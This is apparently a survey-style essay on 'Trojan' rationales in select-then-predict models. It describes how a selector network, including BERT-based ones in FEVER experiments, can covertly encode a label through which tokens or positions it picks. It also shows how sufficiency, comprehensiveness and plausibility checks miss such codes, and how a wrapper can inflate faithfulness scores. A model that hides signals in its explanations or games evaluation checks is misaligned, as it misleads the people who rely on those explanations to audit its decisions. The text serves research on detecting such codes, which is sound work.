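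To test how easily a predictor picks up such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these effectively random picks labelled about 95% of the training reviews correctly for aroma. Given the same picks, a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right, where guessing would give 50%, so the picks contained little real sentiment.

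The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, which Liu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. If the selector had been signalling the label consistently, it would have done so in new reviews too, so the predictor had probably memorized accidental patterns in the training selections. The experiment therefore supports the third step, in which the predictor fits any correlation it finds, but the two networks had not developed a working code.

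### Colour words, a full stop and a dash

Several trained models have produced rationales that look like codes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* trained the model of Lei and colleagues to predict whether a reviewer liked a beer's look from short passages about its appearance. Training penalised rationales that had more than three pieces or contained more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colours. From a positive passage about a "dark-brown/black color with a huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected the words about colour and left out the head and the lacing (the foam that sticks to the glass). From a negative passage that compared the beer to swamp water, it selected "yellow", "really cloudy lots" and two instances of "no".

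Most of these passages begin with the beer's colour, so the selector can nearly always choose a colour word. The paper concludes that the selector had learned to divide colour words into two groups, one for each label, which would be the vocabulary split described above. The model classified 76.4% of the development passages correctly, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full passages, and the paper takes the drop as a sign that the code generalized poorly.

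This is an inference from the selected words, since the paper did not measure how the model divided the colours or how well colour alone predicts the rating. If reviewers tend to prefer the look of dark beers, "dark-brown" is weak but real evidence of the rating. Both instances of "no" come from "no head, no lacing", which is a genuine complaint. The lower accuracy could also have come from reading so few words, although the paper's own model, which adds a third network, reached 80.4% with short rationales.

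If the colours were a code, the usual comparison with human annotations could have missed it, because a colour word in a sentence about appearance counts as a correct selection.

A second experiment in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* provides better evidence. A classifier first predicted the label from the full text, and the selector received this prediction before choosing any words. The experiment again used short passages about appearance, but with equal numbers of positive and negative labels, and the rationales averaged eight words. A separate network, which had no influence on the selector, learned to predict the label from the words left out.

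| How the model chooses words | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Selector of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector with the predicted label as input | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Whole text, nothing left out | 87.1% | 51.3% |

When the selector received the label as input, its selections let the predictor match the accuracy of a model that read the full text. Yet the words it left out were more informative than those left out by a random selection. Rationales that contained so little of the evidence probably could not have supported such accurate predictions through their meaning alone. From the passage about swamp water, this selector chose a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

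The same thing happened with complete beer reviews, from which the models selected 10% of the words. Giving the selector the label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered the share of selected words that matched human annotations from 86.1% to 68.4%. Zheng and colleagues designed the code for their black box by hand, whereas this model learned its own in training.

Punctuation codes have appeared in models without this extra input. Liu and colleagues show a positive review of a beer's appearance from which the standard model selected only a full stop. They explain it as a code in which the presence of a full stop indicates "positive", and they call the example cherry-picked. *Folded Rationalization* (2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a lone dash as negative. Some beer reviewers put dashes between their remarks on look, smell and taste, so a dash can occur in a review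 with either label. These examples do not show how often trained models rely on punctuation.

Liu and colleagues looked for such patterns more systematically by adding a third network, called an attacker, that selects tokens from a review to make the predictor return the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get the label "positive". A predictor that responds only to real praise should be harder to fool, because the attacker has to find praise in a negative review. On three sets of beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the standard model.

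However, a successful attack doesn't prove that the model uses a code. Many reviews contain both praise and criticism. In the film review, an attacker could pass "drags" to a predictor that understood the word and get a negative label. One would expect attacks to succeed often against a predictor that relies on meaningless patterns, but mixed reviews could explain some of the successes.

### Fact-checking without the claim

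People can disagree about which words in a film or beer review count as evidence. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, avoided some of this difficulty by using FEVER, a collection of short claims, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it. Nobody can do this task without seeing the claim, since a reader given only a passage about the composer Harris Jayaraj, for example, can't tell whether the claim paired with it is true.

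Holvoet used a model in which both the selector and the predictor are BERT networks. The selector reads the claim followed by the passage, and passes on 10% or 20% of the tokens. In one set of training runs, she added a penalty for every selected token from the claim:

$$L_{\text{claim}}=\sum_{i=1}^{s}m_i$$

Here m_i is the mask entry for token i, and s is the position of the marker between the claim and the passage. The selector still received the claim but was penalized for passing any of it to the predictor. If the selector only picked out evidence, the predictor should have done little better than a model that was not given the claims.

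To measure how much a model depends on an arrangement between its two parts, Holvoet defines a degree of unfaithfulness. Let p be the predictor that trained with the selector, and p* a model that trained separately on full texts. Both read the same rationales:

$$u=\text{acc}\big(p(m(x)\odot x)\big)-\text{acc}\big(p^{*}(m(x)\odot x)\big)$$

A value near zero means that an outside model can use the rationales as well as the selector's partner can, while a high value means that only the partner can use them. The table shows the run with the highest validation accuracy in each setting. The degrees of unfaithfulness match the models' validation accuracies, which differ slightly from the test accuracies shown.

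| Model | Share of the claim selected | Test accuracy | Accuracy of p* on the rationales | Degree of unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, claim and passage | – | 0.92 | – | – |
| BERT, passage only | – | 0.56 | – | – |
| No claim penalty, 10% of tokens | 90% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| No claim penalty, 20% of tokens | 93% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Claim penalty, 10% of tokens | 0% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
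| Claim penalty, 20% of tokens | 0% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The penalty stopped the selectors from passing on any tokens from the claims, but the predictors still labelled 80% and 78% of the test cases correctly. A model trained on the entire passages without the claims labelled only 56% correctly, even though it had five to ten times as many tokens to read. The additional information must have come from the selectors, which had read the claims.

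The code is unlikely to rely on the number of selected tokens. The model selects a fixed share of each input during testing, so that number depends on the input's length and cannot vary freely with the label. The code is also unlikely to rely on fractional mask values, which could carry a signal during training, because the test mask contains only zeros and ones. The label must therefore be recoverable from which tokens the selector chose or from their positions.

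The claim penalty blocked the honest solution, so these runs show that the networks can learn to pass the label on when they have no alternative. Holvoet also trained the model without the penalty, seven times for each selection size, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the initial weights and the random sampling of masks. The models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim for the rationale. Some that selected only 2% to 4% still reached a validation accuracy of 0.85 to 0.86 and a test accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77.

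These models were not penalized for selecting the claim, but they left it out almost entirely and still did far better than the model that saw only passages. Over all unpenalized runs, the degree of unfaithfulness averaged 0.21 when the model selected 10% of the tokens and 0.11 when it selected 20%. With the claim penalty, the averages were 0.25 and 0.29. At 10%, ordinary training therefore produced nearly as much unfaithfulness as the penalty, which was meant to produce it. Training may favor leaving out the claim more when the selection is small, because the claim would take up much of it. Holvoet also tested a corrective loss that lowered these values.

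The experiment was less successful on MultiRC, a reading test in which the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The penalty applied to the question and answer. The penalized models selected nothing from either and reached test accuracies of 0.60 and 0.64, with a degree of unfaithfulness of just 0.03 and 0.08. Without the penalty, the accuracies were 0.59 and 0.63, and BERT with the full text got only 0.74. Holvoet still takes the results as evidence of encoding because they are better than chance. But her main results for MultiRC include no model trained on passages alone, so patterns in the passages or an uneven mix of labels could explain some of the accuracy.

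### The code that Holvoet could not find

Holvoet could not work out how the FEVER models encoded their labels. With the claim penalty, the models selected mostly nouns and numbers, rarely verbs, and often the same word more than once. One rationale consisted almost entirely of "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", repeated several times. She tried to estimate each word's contribution with Shapley value sampling, which changes parts of the input and records the effect on the output. The method required too much computation for inputs of this length and gave no conclusive results. She suspects that the signal is in the mask. Training a classifier on masks alone could test this.

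Her examples also allow a simpler explanation. Perhaps the selector just picked words from the passage that matched or contradicted the claim. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", the penalized model selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the passage. For the claim that the film *Wish Upon* did not star Ryan Phillippe, it selected his name from the cast list, along with "upon", "thriller", "sydney" and "2017". Several of these words would be useful to someone who had the claims.

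The full-text model's accuracy of 0.49 does little to rule this out. That model had learned to compare claims with passages, but here it received fragments of passages without claims. It would probably have done badly even if the selector had chosen the most relevant words. The comparison with the passage-only model is more informative, because that model had at least learned to work without claims.

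Relevance alone cannot explain the result either. If the claim were "Harris Jayaraj is Brazilian" instead, a selector that chose the most relevant evidence would still select "Harris", "Jayaraj" and "Indian", because those words now refute the claim. The predictor would receive the same rationale for a true claim and a false one, so it could not distinguish them. To reach an accuracy of 80%, the selector must often choose differently depending on whether the claim is true.

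The selector could encode the label by matching words, without an arbitrary signal. If it favours passage words that also occur in the claim, it would pick "Indian" for the original claim, but perhaps only the name and some filler for the altered one. The predictor could then learn that a rationale containing a specific fact usually means "supports".

It is still encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, because the words "Harris", "Jayaraj" and "Indian" give no information about an unseen claim, but the selector's choice of them makes "supports" more likely. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the selector would be dominant. A reader who sees the claim next to the highlighted passage will naturally assume that the predictor compared the two, but the predictor never received the claim, so the selector must have made the comparison.

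## Why these rationales pass the sufficiency check and explain nothing

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) says that lower sufficiency scores, which are the better ones, imply higher faithfulness, because they indicate that the rationale alone contains enough information to make the same prediction. But a rationale that carries a code contains enough information too, so the inference fails. The argument runs as follows:

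1. A rationale passes the sufficiency check if it alone leads to the label that the full text leads to.
2. Under a working code, the rationale leads to that label because the selection reveals the selector's verdict.
3. The predictor can decode the verdict without using what the words mean.
4. A rationale can therefore pass the check even if the meaning of its words had no effect on the label.

The check still rules out some bad rationales, because random words that don't encode the label usually fail it. But it can't distinguish words that are good evidence for the label from words that merely encode it.

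### Bits from the mask and bits from the words

When placeholders mark the hidden positions, the predictor receives both the mask, M, and the words at the selected positions, X_M. Together they make up the rationale, R. The mutual information I(Y;R) is the average number of bits that R provides about the label Y. By the chain rule of information theory, it splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;R)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;X_M\mid M)$$

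The mask term, I(Y;M), measures how much information the positions alone give about the label. The word term, I(Y;X_M|M), measures how much the words add once the positions are known. Sufficiency depends only on the sum of the two terms. If a code uses only the mask, all of its information is in the mask term.

Suppose we run the counting model from earlier on 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. The model selects the first word of a review if its verdict is positive and the first two if it is negative. Suppose also that its hidden classifier correctly labels 90% of the reviews in each class.

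| Rationale | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 450 | 50 |
| Two words | 50 | 450 |

The predictor answers "positive" when it receives one word and "negative" when it receives two, so it gets 900 reviews right. Before it sees the rationale, its uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Afterwards the uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.469\ \text{bits}$$

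The mask term is therefore about 0.531 bits. If the opening words are equally common in the positive and negative reviews of each row, the word term is zero. Deleting the hidden tokens changes nothing here, because the predictor can still count the tokens that remain.

A person who judges the reviews by the meaning of these words has to guess, and gets about 500 of the 1,000 right. Real reviews occasionally open with a revealing word. If 40 began with something like "Superb" or "Avoid", the person would get those 40 right and half of the other 960, for a total of 520, or 52%.

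By contrast, if a selector passes on the first ten words of every review and all the reviews have the same length, its mask never varies and the mask term is zero. If the ten words always leave the predictor 70% sure of its answer, the word term is about 0.119 bits, less than a quarter of what the code provides. A sufficiency check would score the code higher, although only the ten-word rationale gives a reader any evidence.

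The split does not separate codes from evidence perfectly. An arbitrary token code or a vocabulary split can put part of its signal in the word term, because the predictor has to see which token was selected. The mask term also includes any information that the mask and the words share. If a selector chose strong evidence and also encoded its predicted label in the mask, the mask term could be large and the word term small, even though the words would convince a reader.

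### Which classifier does the score use?

The sufficiency score is f(x) − f(r), so it needs a classifier f that can take both the full text and the rationale as input. The models that DeYoung and colleagues scored could do this. The predictor in a select-then-predict model has never been trained on a full text, so it is unclear what f should be. The choice of f determines the result for the counting model. The table assumes that the predictor gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and treats any input longer than one word as negative.

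| What f is | Label scored | f(x) | f(r) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's output on the rationale, used for both values | "positive" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The whole model, run again on the rationale (average over all reviews) | The model's label | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The predictor alone, given the full text of a positive review | "negative" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The predictor alone, given the full text of a positive review | "positive" | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

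Using the predictor's output for both values gives a sufficiency score of zero for every model of this design, whether or not its rationales encode the label, because the check compares a number with itself.

Running the whole model again on the rationale alone can expose the code, because the hidden classifier must then classify "The" or "The plot" without the rest of the text. If it labels every such fragment positive, the one-word rationales score 0 and the two-word rationales score 0.8. But a selector that passed on very short texts unchanged would go undetected. "The" would still produce "positive" and "The plot" "negative", so every rationale would score 0.

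If the predictor receives the full text, the score depends on how the predictor handles an unfamiliar input. Here it receives nine tokens instead of one or two and outputs "negative". The formula of DeYoung and colleagues uses the label predicted from the full text, which gives the rationale a poor score of 0.8. With the label that the complete model returned, the same rationale scores −0.8, which is better than the supposedly perfect score of 0.

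DeYoung and colleagues avoided this problem by not scoring select-then-predict models. They claim that such models are inherently faithful, but add in a footnote that this assumes independent encoders (selectors) and decoders (predictors). One of the models they list trains its two parts jointly, so they probably mean that the networks share no weights, which does not stop the selector from encoding the label in its choice of tokens.

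One of their own results shows why the exemption matters. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the model of Lei and colleagues, trained without human rationales, reached an F1 score of 0.718 (a measure of classification quality where 1 is perfect). The overlap between the tokens it selected and those annotators marked was 0.000. The model may have found clues in words the annotators didn't mark, such as those in the claim, so this result doesn't prove that it used a code, but a faithfulness check should at least have flagged that possibility.

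### Sufficiency as a training condition

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, sufficiency is a condition that a rationale should satisfy:

$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$$

Here X is the full text. The condition concerns the label in the data and what an ideal predictor could infer from R, so it doesn't require choosing a classifier f. But an ideal predictor can use the code to infer the label. The paper points out that the code based on the first and last words satisfies the condition if the text determines the label.

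If the text leaves some doubt about the label, one mask per label may not satisfy the sufficiency condition exactly. The selector would then need the larger code described by Jethani and colleagues, which conveys the label's probability.

The paper also proves that the predictor's part of the training loss reaches its minimum exactly when the sufficiency condition holds, so joint training directly optimizes for sufficiency. Confirming afterwards that the rationales are sufficient shows that training succeeded, but not how it succeeded.

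A stricter definition of sufficiency would rule out the counting code. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), which studies classifier explanations in general, starts from the requirement that the selected features guarantee the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains. "The" fails this test because rewriting the rest of the review can change the hidden classifier's prediction. The dominant selector's "disappointed" also fails, because replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the label.

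Few tasks allow explanations this strong. In nine of the ten datasets the paper analyses, no classifier that fits the labels has an explainer that meets the requirement. A weaker version, deletion sufficiency, requires only that the prediction stay the same when parts of the original input are deleted. Such explanations always exist, but the paper identifies tasks in which they provide no information about the classifier.

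### Checking the words left out

Comprehensiveness seems to close the gap, because the counting model passes "The" to its predictor and leaves the real evidence, "acting" and "superb", in the remaining text. The two checks can even rank the same rationales in opposite orders. The predictor returns "positive" for "The" but "negative" for "acting", "superb", so "The" scores higher on sufficiency. If the whole model reads the remaining text, removing "The" leaves its prediction unchanged, while removing "acting" and "superb" probably reverses it, so "acting", "superb" scores higher on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines this kind of conflict across several measures.

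Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector can send the evidence along with its signal, which defeats this check. An ordinary classifier that doesn't use the code would predict the label confidently from the rationale "The", "acting", "superb", but not from the remaining words. The rationale would score about as well as "acting", "superb" did in the first table, where the sufficiency was 0.04 and the comprehensiveness was 0.65.

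Whether the reply also defeats the condition in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* depends on what the check can see. With Rᶜ for the leftover words, that condition is

$$H(Y\mid R^c)\;\ge\;H(Y\mid R)+h$$

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and h is a margin set in advance. The paper defines Rᶜ with blanks at the selected positions, so the blanks reveal the mask. An ideal predictor could read the code from the gaps in the leftover text just as the model's own predictor reads it from the rationale. The mask term then appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out, which leaves

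$$I(Y;X_M\mid M)-I(Y;X_{\bar M}\mid M)\;\ge\;h$$

where X with a barred M stands for the leftover words. The selected words must now tell an ideal predictor at least h bits more than the leftover words do, beyond what the mask already reveals. The bare counting code fails because its words add nothing. Adding "acting" and "superb" helps little if they only confirm the verdict that the mask has already given away.

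Zheng and colleagues' reply therefore works against a classifier that has not learned the code, which is the kind the standard score uses. It also works if the program closes the gaps in the leftover text well enough to hide the cue, but it is weaker against a network trained on leftover text with visible gaps.

This complicates one of the earlier experiments, in which a selector received the predicted label and a separate network reached 85.8% accuracy from the words it left out. The network may have used evidence in those words, but it may also have inferred the label from the gaps. Both explanations suggest a code, because in the first case the rationale needed another way to convey the label, and in the second the mask encoded it.

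People who read the words a selector left out are unlikely to look for a code in the gaps. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* asked people to guess the sentiment of beer reviews from the words that the standard selector had left out. They were right 63.5% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on this kind of text. The network may have used the gaps, or it may have used weak word associations that people don't notice.

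### Why a convincing rationale is no safer

Requiring rationales to be plausible would rule out a lone "The", but a model can meet this requirement without being any more transparent. The disguised model of Zheng and colleagues does so by picking sentiment words that fit its hidden classifier's verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal, not just as a test. Drawing on research about how people explain things to each other, they list several purposes of explanation, including teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. Plausibility serves persuasion, but someone who asks why a model returned a label wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. When the model is wrong, a plausible rationale can make a bad decision look like an innocent mistake. They therefore regard pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem.

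Rewarding a selector for agreeing with human annotations can cause harm. In the dominant selector example, this reward favors hiding "Iran" and showing "disappointed".

Low agreement with annotators can still be a warning sign. Holvoet measured the overlap between selected and human-marked tokens by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. In the fact-checking models free to select the claim, the overlap averaged 0.15 when they selected 10% of the tokens and 0.24 at 20%. In the models penalized for selecting the claim, which had to convey the label in some other way, it averaged 0.08 and 0.13. Low agreement therefore coincided with the Trojan behaviour she was looking for. She cautions that high agreement does not show that a model relied on the selected words, and it would not show this for the disguised model.

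### Can people predict what the selector will choose?

Zheng and colleagues tested how well people could understand two trained selectors, the HardKuma model of Bastings and colleagues and the model of Lei and colleagues trained with REINFORCE. They used single-sentence film reviews with five labels from strongly negative to strongly positive. HardKuma selected 24.9% of the words and classified 47.3% of the test sentences correctly, while the model of Lei and colleagues selected 23.1% of the words and classified 43.3% of the sentences correctly.

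The researchers replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". They used BERT to generate 30 words that fitted the sentence, then filtered these with a dictionary of synonyms. Five graduate students checked 100 of the altered sentences. They judged that 91 had kept their sentiment and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

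Zheng and colleagues then counted how often the selection changed although the predicted label did not. This happened after 33.5% of the replacements in the HardKuma model and 22.6% in the REINFORCE model. Usually only one word entered or left the rationale. These changes affected the replaced word itself 78.3% of the time in the REINFORCE model but only 29.6% of the time in the HardKuma model, where the others often occurred five or more words away.

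These figures are not evidence of a code. The counting model would have passed this test perfectly, because it would select the same positions after any replacement that left its prediction unchanged. A selector that uses no code, however, might switch between two equally good words after a trivial edit. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that the instability could serve as a subtle cue. That is possible, for example if small changes in the mask convey small changes in the selector's confidence, but they did not test whether either predictor used such a cue.

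They also asked graduate students who knew machine learning to predict the selectors' behaviour. Each participant studied ten examples of a sentence before and after a replacement, with the selected words in bold, then answered 20 questions that each offered a real pair of rationales and a mismatched one. Of the 80 answers, 45 (56%) were correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

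The study has too few answers to rule out a modest ability to predict the selections, and a rate of 65% would still be compatible with the result. Still, the study suggests that ten examples are not enough to learn how these selectors work, which is a problem for anyone hoping to detect a code by reading rationales.

Predicting the selections would not be enough either. Participants who saw ten examples from the counting model would probably notice that it always selected one or two opening words, and could reject any alternative that broke the pattern. They might score 100% without knowing why the hidden classifier labelled one film review positive and another negative.

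### What "faithful" should mean

Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it accurately describes causal information about the decision. A Trojan rationale is faithful by this standard because the predictor computed the label from it. But they call an interpretation human-aligned only if the model behaves as readers of the interpretation expect, and a Trojan rationale is misaligned because the model doesn't behave that way.

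They also argue that the select-then-predict design can't guarantee any of the things a reader might reasonably assume about a rationale. For example, the words might not support the decision, or the selector might have made the decision before choosing them. The risk is greatest when the selector and the predictor are both trained on the task.

Holvoet calls the same behaviour unfaithful. For her, a faithful rationale shows that the model relied only on the meaning of the selected words. Her degree of unfaithfulness measures how much better the model's own predictor does on the rationales than a separately trained predictor does.

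Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the selector. They compare a rationale with the features that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. Few people would accept these features as an explanation, although they also condense the input and are often similar for similar images, because the network that computed them is a black box. The selector is also a black box, even though its output consists of words.

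Three versions of the hidden classifier show where these views differ. The table assumes that the classifier is right 90% of the time and that a separate predictor can recover its prediction from any sensible evidence.

| Model | Jacovi and Goldberg | Holvoet's degree of unfaithfulness | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting code, opening words only | Faithful, misaligned | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | Selector opaque |
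| Counting code plus the evidence | Faithful, misaligned | About 0 | Selector opaque |
| Sentiment words chosen to fit the verdict | Misaligned, with a dominant selector | About 0 | Selector opaque |

Holvoet's measure separates the bare code from the others but does not detect the two disguised models, although the code plus the evidence is unfaithful by her own verbal definition. Zheng and colleagues object to all three, but they would object just as much to an honest selector that nobody understood. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition covers all three and excludes honest models, but applying it requires knowing what the model does and what its readers expect.

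Much of the disagreement comes from what each side wants the rationale to explain. The rationale "The" is an accurate account of what the predictor received, but it leaves out almost everything about how the whole model got from the review to the label, which is what someone affected by a decision usually wants to know.

Suppose an insurer's model uses the counting code to reject a customer's claim and shows her two words from her letter as the rationale. If the rationale is merely misaligned, the insurer could correct her expectations by explaining that two words mean "rejected". She would then fully understand the predictor but still have nothing to dispute. On Holvoet's view, she could argue that the words do not support a rejection, and the insurer could measure how often a separate predictor agrees. If Zheng and colleagues are right, she should ask why the selector chose two words instead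 of one, which the insurer can't answer without inspecting the model's internals.

A rationale should also help developers tell whether the model chose the wrong words or misread the right ones, but these rationales do not. In the worked example, all 100 errors come from the hidden classifier, and the predictor decodes every selection correctly. Yet the opening words look like a bad selection in all 1,000 reviews, including the 900 that the model labels correctly. Developers could infer from a high degree of unfaithfulness that the networks were using a code, but not what the code was or which reviews the hidden classifier had misread.

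People who want advice from a model can trust it too little or too much. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an incomprehensible rationale may cause a user to distrust a reasonable prediction, which would apply to 900 of the counting model's predictions. The disguised model always selects words that fit its label, so someone who trusts a label whenever its rationale looks sensible would accept all 1,000 labels, including the 100 that are wrong.

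## Testing rationales with an independent predictor

A predictor can use a code only if it has learned it. In the counting model, one word means "positive" and two mean "negative", and the predictor reaches 90% accuracy because it learned this rule together with the selector. A predictor that has learned to classify film reviews but hasn't learned the rule receives "The" or "The plot" and has to guess. Developers can therefore test a model by giving its rationales to an independent predictor. If that predictor is much less accurate than the original, the original was probably using something other than the meaning of the words.

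The value of the comparison depends on the second predictor's training data, which could be the selector's own rationales, full texts or randomly masked texts.

### Training on the selections

Suppose a developer discards the counting model's predictor and trains a new one on the same rationales. Most one-word rationales are labeled "positive" and most two-word ones "negative", so the new predictor learns the rule and also reaches 90%. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, a test that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019. As Jethani and colleagues describe it, ROAR trains and tests a new model on the selector's masked inputs.

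Puli and colleagues instead describe ROAR as training the new model on what the selector left out, with placeholders at the selected positions. An explanation scores well if this model does badly. Hsia and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with both a keep-and-retrain test and a remove-and-retrain test, which probably explains the difference. Puli and colleagues also treat FRESH as a removal test that deletes the selected inputs instead of masking them. FRESH as described earlier, however, trains a classifier on the extracted snippets. That version has the same weakness as keep-and-retrain, because the classifier can learn any code the snippets contain.

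Like comprehensiveness, a removal test catches the counting model, which leaves the evidence unselected, but it can miss a selector that includes the evidence in its selection. Puli and colleagues prove this with their coin-toss model, in which one bit, c, decides which of two others, a or b, usually agrees with the label. The selector shows the bit that c picks and always hides c itself.

After removal, the new model receives the coin toss c and the bit that is irrelevant for that value of c. Since c alone doesn't predict the label, the new model can only guess. The selector therefore gets the best possible score, even though its selection leaves out c, the reason for its choice.

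### Training on full texts

A predictor trained on full texts has not learned the code. Holvoet used such a model for her degree of unfaithfulness. But the model was also never trained on inputs like two words among seven blanks, so training did not determine its output for them. Its accuracy may drop because of the format alone, even if the two words are excellent evidence.

Hsia and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves in sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two scores from the ERASER benchmark that also depend on how a classifier responds to fragments of a text. They reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. The scores then add up to f(r) − f(x∖r), the classifier's confidence on the rationale minus its confidence on the rest of the text. This sum can't exceed 1.

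They build a wrapper around an existing classifier in two steps. First they train a detector network to recognize whether an input is an original text, a rationale for a particular label or the text that remains after removing one. With two labels there are five cases. Then they set the output for each case:

1. For an original text, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual output, so the predictions and the rationales stay the same.
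2. For a rationale, it returns the corresponding label with a probability of 1.
3. For a leftover text, it gives that label a probability of 0.

The table shows the results on the benchmark's film reviews for rationales that contain 10% of the tokens. The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper.

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness | With the wrapper | Sum of both scores | With the wrapper |
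|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words get a better total with the wrapper than LIME's words do without it. The explanations themselves did not improve, because the wrapper changes the output only for inputs that no user would submit. Most of the gain is in comprehensiveness, because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average when it received only the leftover text, where the ideal is zero. Sufficiency had little room to rise, since the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it received only the rationale.

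Ordinary training wouldn't produce this wrapper, but the experiment shows that the scores depend on behaviour that accuracy on real texts doesn't constrain. The same could be true of scores from a second predictor trained only on full texts.

### Training on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose a third kind of predictor, called EVAL-X. It trains on fragments, so they are familiar, but coin flips decide which tokens each fragment contains. The objective is

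$$\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid r\odot x)\big]$$

Here r is a mask whose entries are each 1 with a probability of one half, and q is the evaluator, with weights η. The formula resembles the objective for joint training, but the selector is gone, and so is the penalty for selected tokens. Training repeats the following steps until the evaluator stops improving:

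1. Draw a small batch of texts with their labels.
2. Flip a coin for every token in every text and hide the tokens that come up tails.
3. Adjust the evaluator's weights to raise the log-probability of the correct labels.

The developer then passes the model's actual rationales to the evaluator and compares the evaluator's accuracy with that of the model's own predictor. If the evaluator is much less accurate, this suggests that the model's selection of tokens encodes the label.

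Jethani and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained evaluator outputs the true probability of each label given any subset of the input. A text with D tokens has 2ᴰ possible masks, and the coin flips make them all equally likely. The objective is therefore an average of 2ᴰ separate scores, one for each set of positions R:

$$\frac{1}{2^{D}}\sum_{R}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log q_\eta(y\mid x_R)\big]$$

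The coin flips don't depend on the text or its label, so R carries no information about y, and the evaluator can predict y only from x_R, the words at those positions. For a fixed R, the average log-probability is highest when the evaluator's output matches the true frequencies. If 70% of the reviews with "acting" as their sixth word are positive, outputting 0.7 scores −0.61 on average, while outputting 0.9 scores −0.76. The placeholders also show which positions the evaluator received. A flexible enough network can therefore apply a separate rule to each set, and improving one of the 2ᴰ scores need not worsen another.

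The mask term from the previous section is zero in the evaluator's training data, so the evaluator has no code to learn. When it receives "The" from the counting model, it outputs the share of positive reviews among all reviews that begin with "The", not just those in which the selector stopped there. If that share is 50%, the evaluator's prediction is no better than chance. Its prediction is also no better than chance when it receives the word "plot" from the vocabulary split.

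The dominant selector is harder to detect. In the earlier example with "disappointed" and "Iran", the selector's partner gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, while a perfect evaluator gives it 0.6. Both predict the same label, so their accuracies on these reviews are identical. Only the average log-probability differs, falling from −0.33 for the partner to −0.55 for the evaluator.

Real evaluators are not perfectly trained, so Jethani and colleagues checked theirs on the three generated datasets with eleven features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for each. The evaluator's scores were slightly lower than those from the separate models. The largest difference in AUROC (a measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.027. In one dataset the lowest two methods, L2X and INVASE, changed places, although Jethani and colleagues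 say that the order of the methods stayed the same. A review of 200 tokens has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets, so nobody can repeat this check on text.

### Digits and chest X-rays

The clearest results come from images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and a network that received all of them classified 97.8% of the test images correctly. Jethani and colleagues tuned each method to select as few pixels as it could while staying within five percentage points of that accuracy. The table shows three jointly trained methods, including BASE-X, a baseline that Jethani and colleagues created.

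| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X selected a single pixel. An accuracy of 11.4% is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. Even without an evaluator, we can tell that the information comes from which pixel L2X chose, because the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy.

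INVASE's result is harder to interpret because the method selected mostly the same pixels for every digit. The accuracies alone don't show whether the small differences between its selections conveyed the digit or the evaluator performed poorly on this particular set of pixels.

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. L2X selected ten patches of each image. From these patches, its own predictor classified 75.0% of the 300 test images correctly, but EVAL-X classified only 54.0% correctly. About half of the X-rays in the collection showed the condition, so 54.0% is close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 of the X-rays, without knowing the order of the methods, and ranked L2X last on average.

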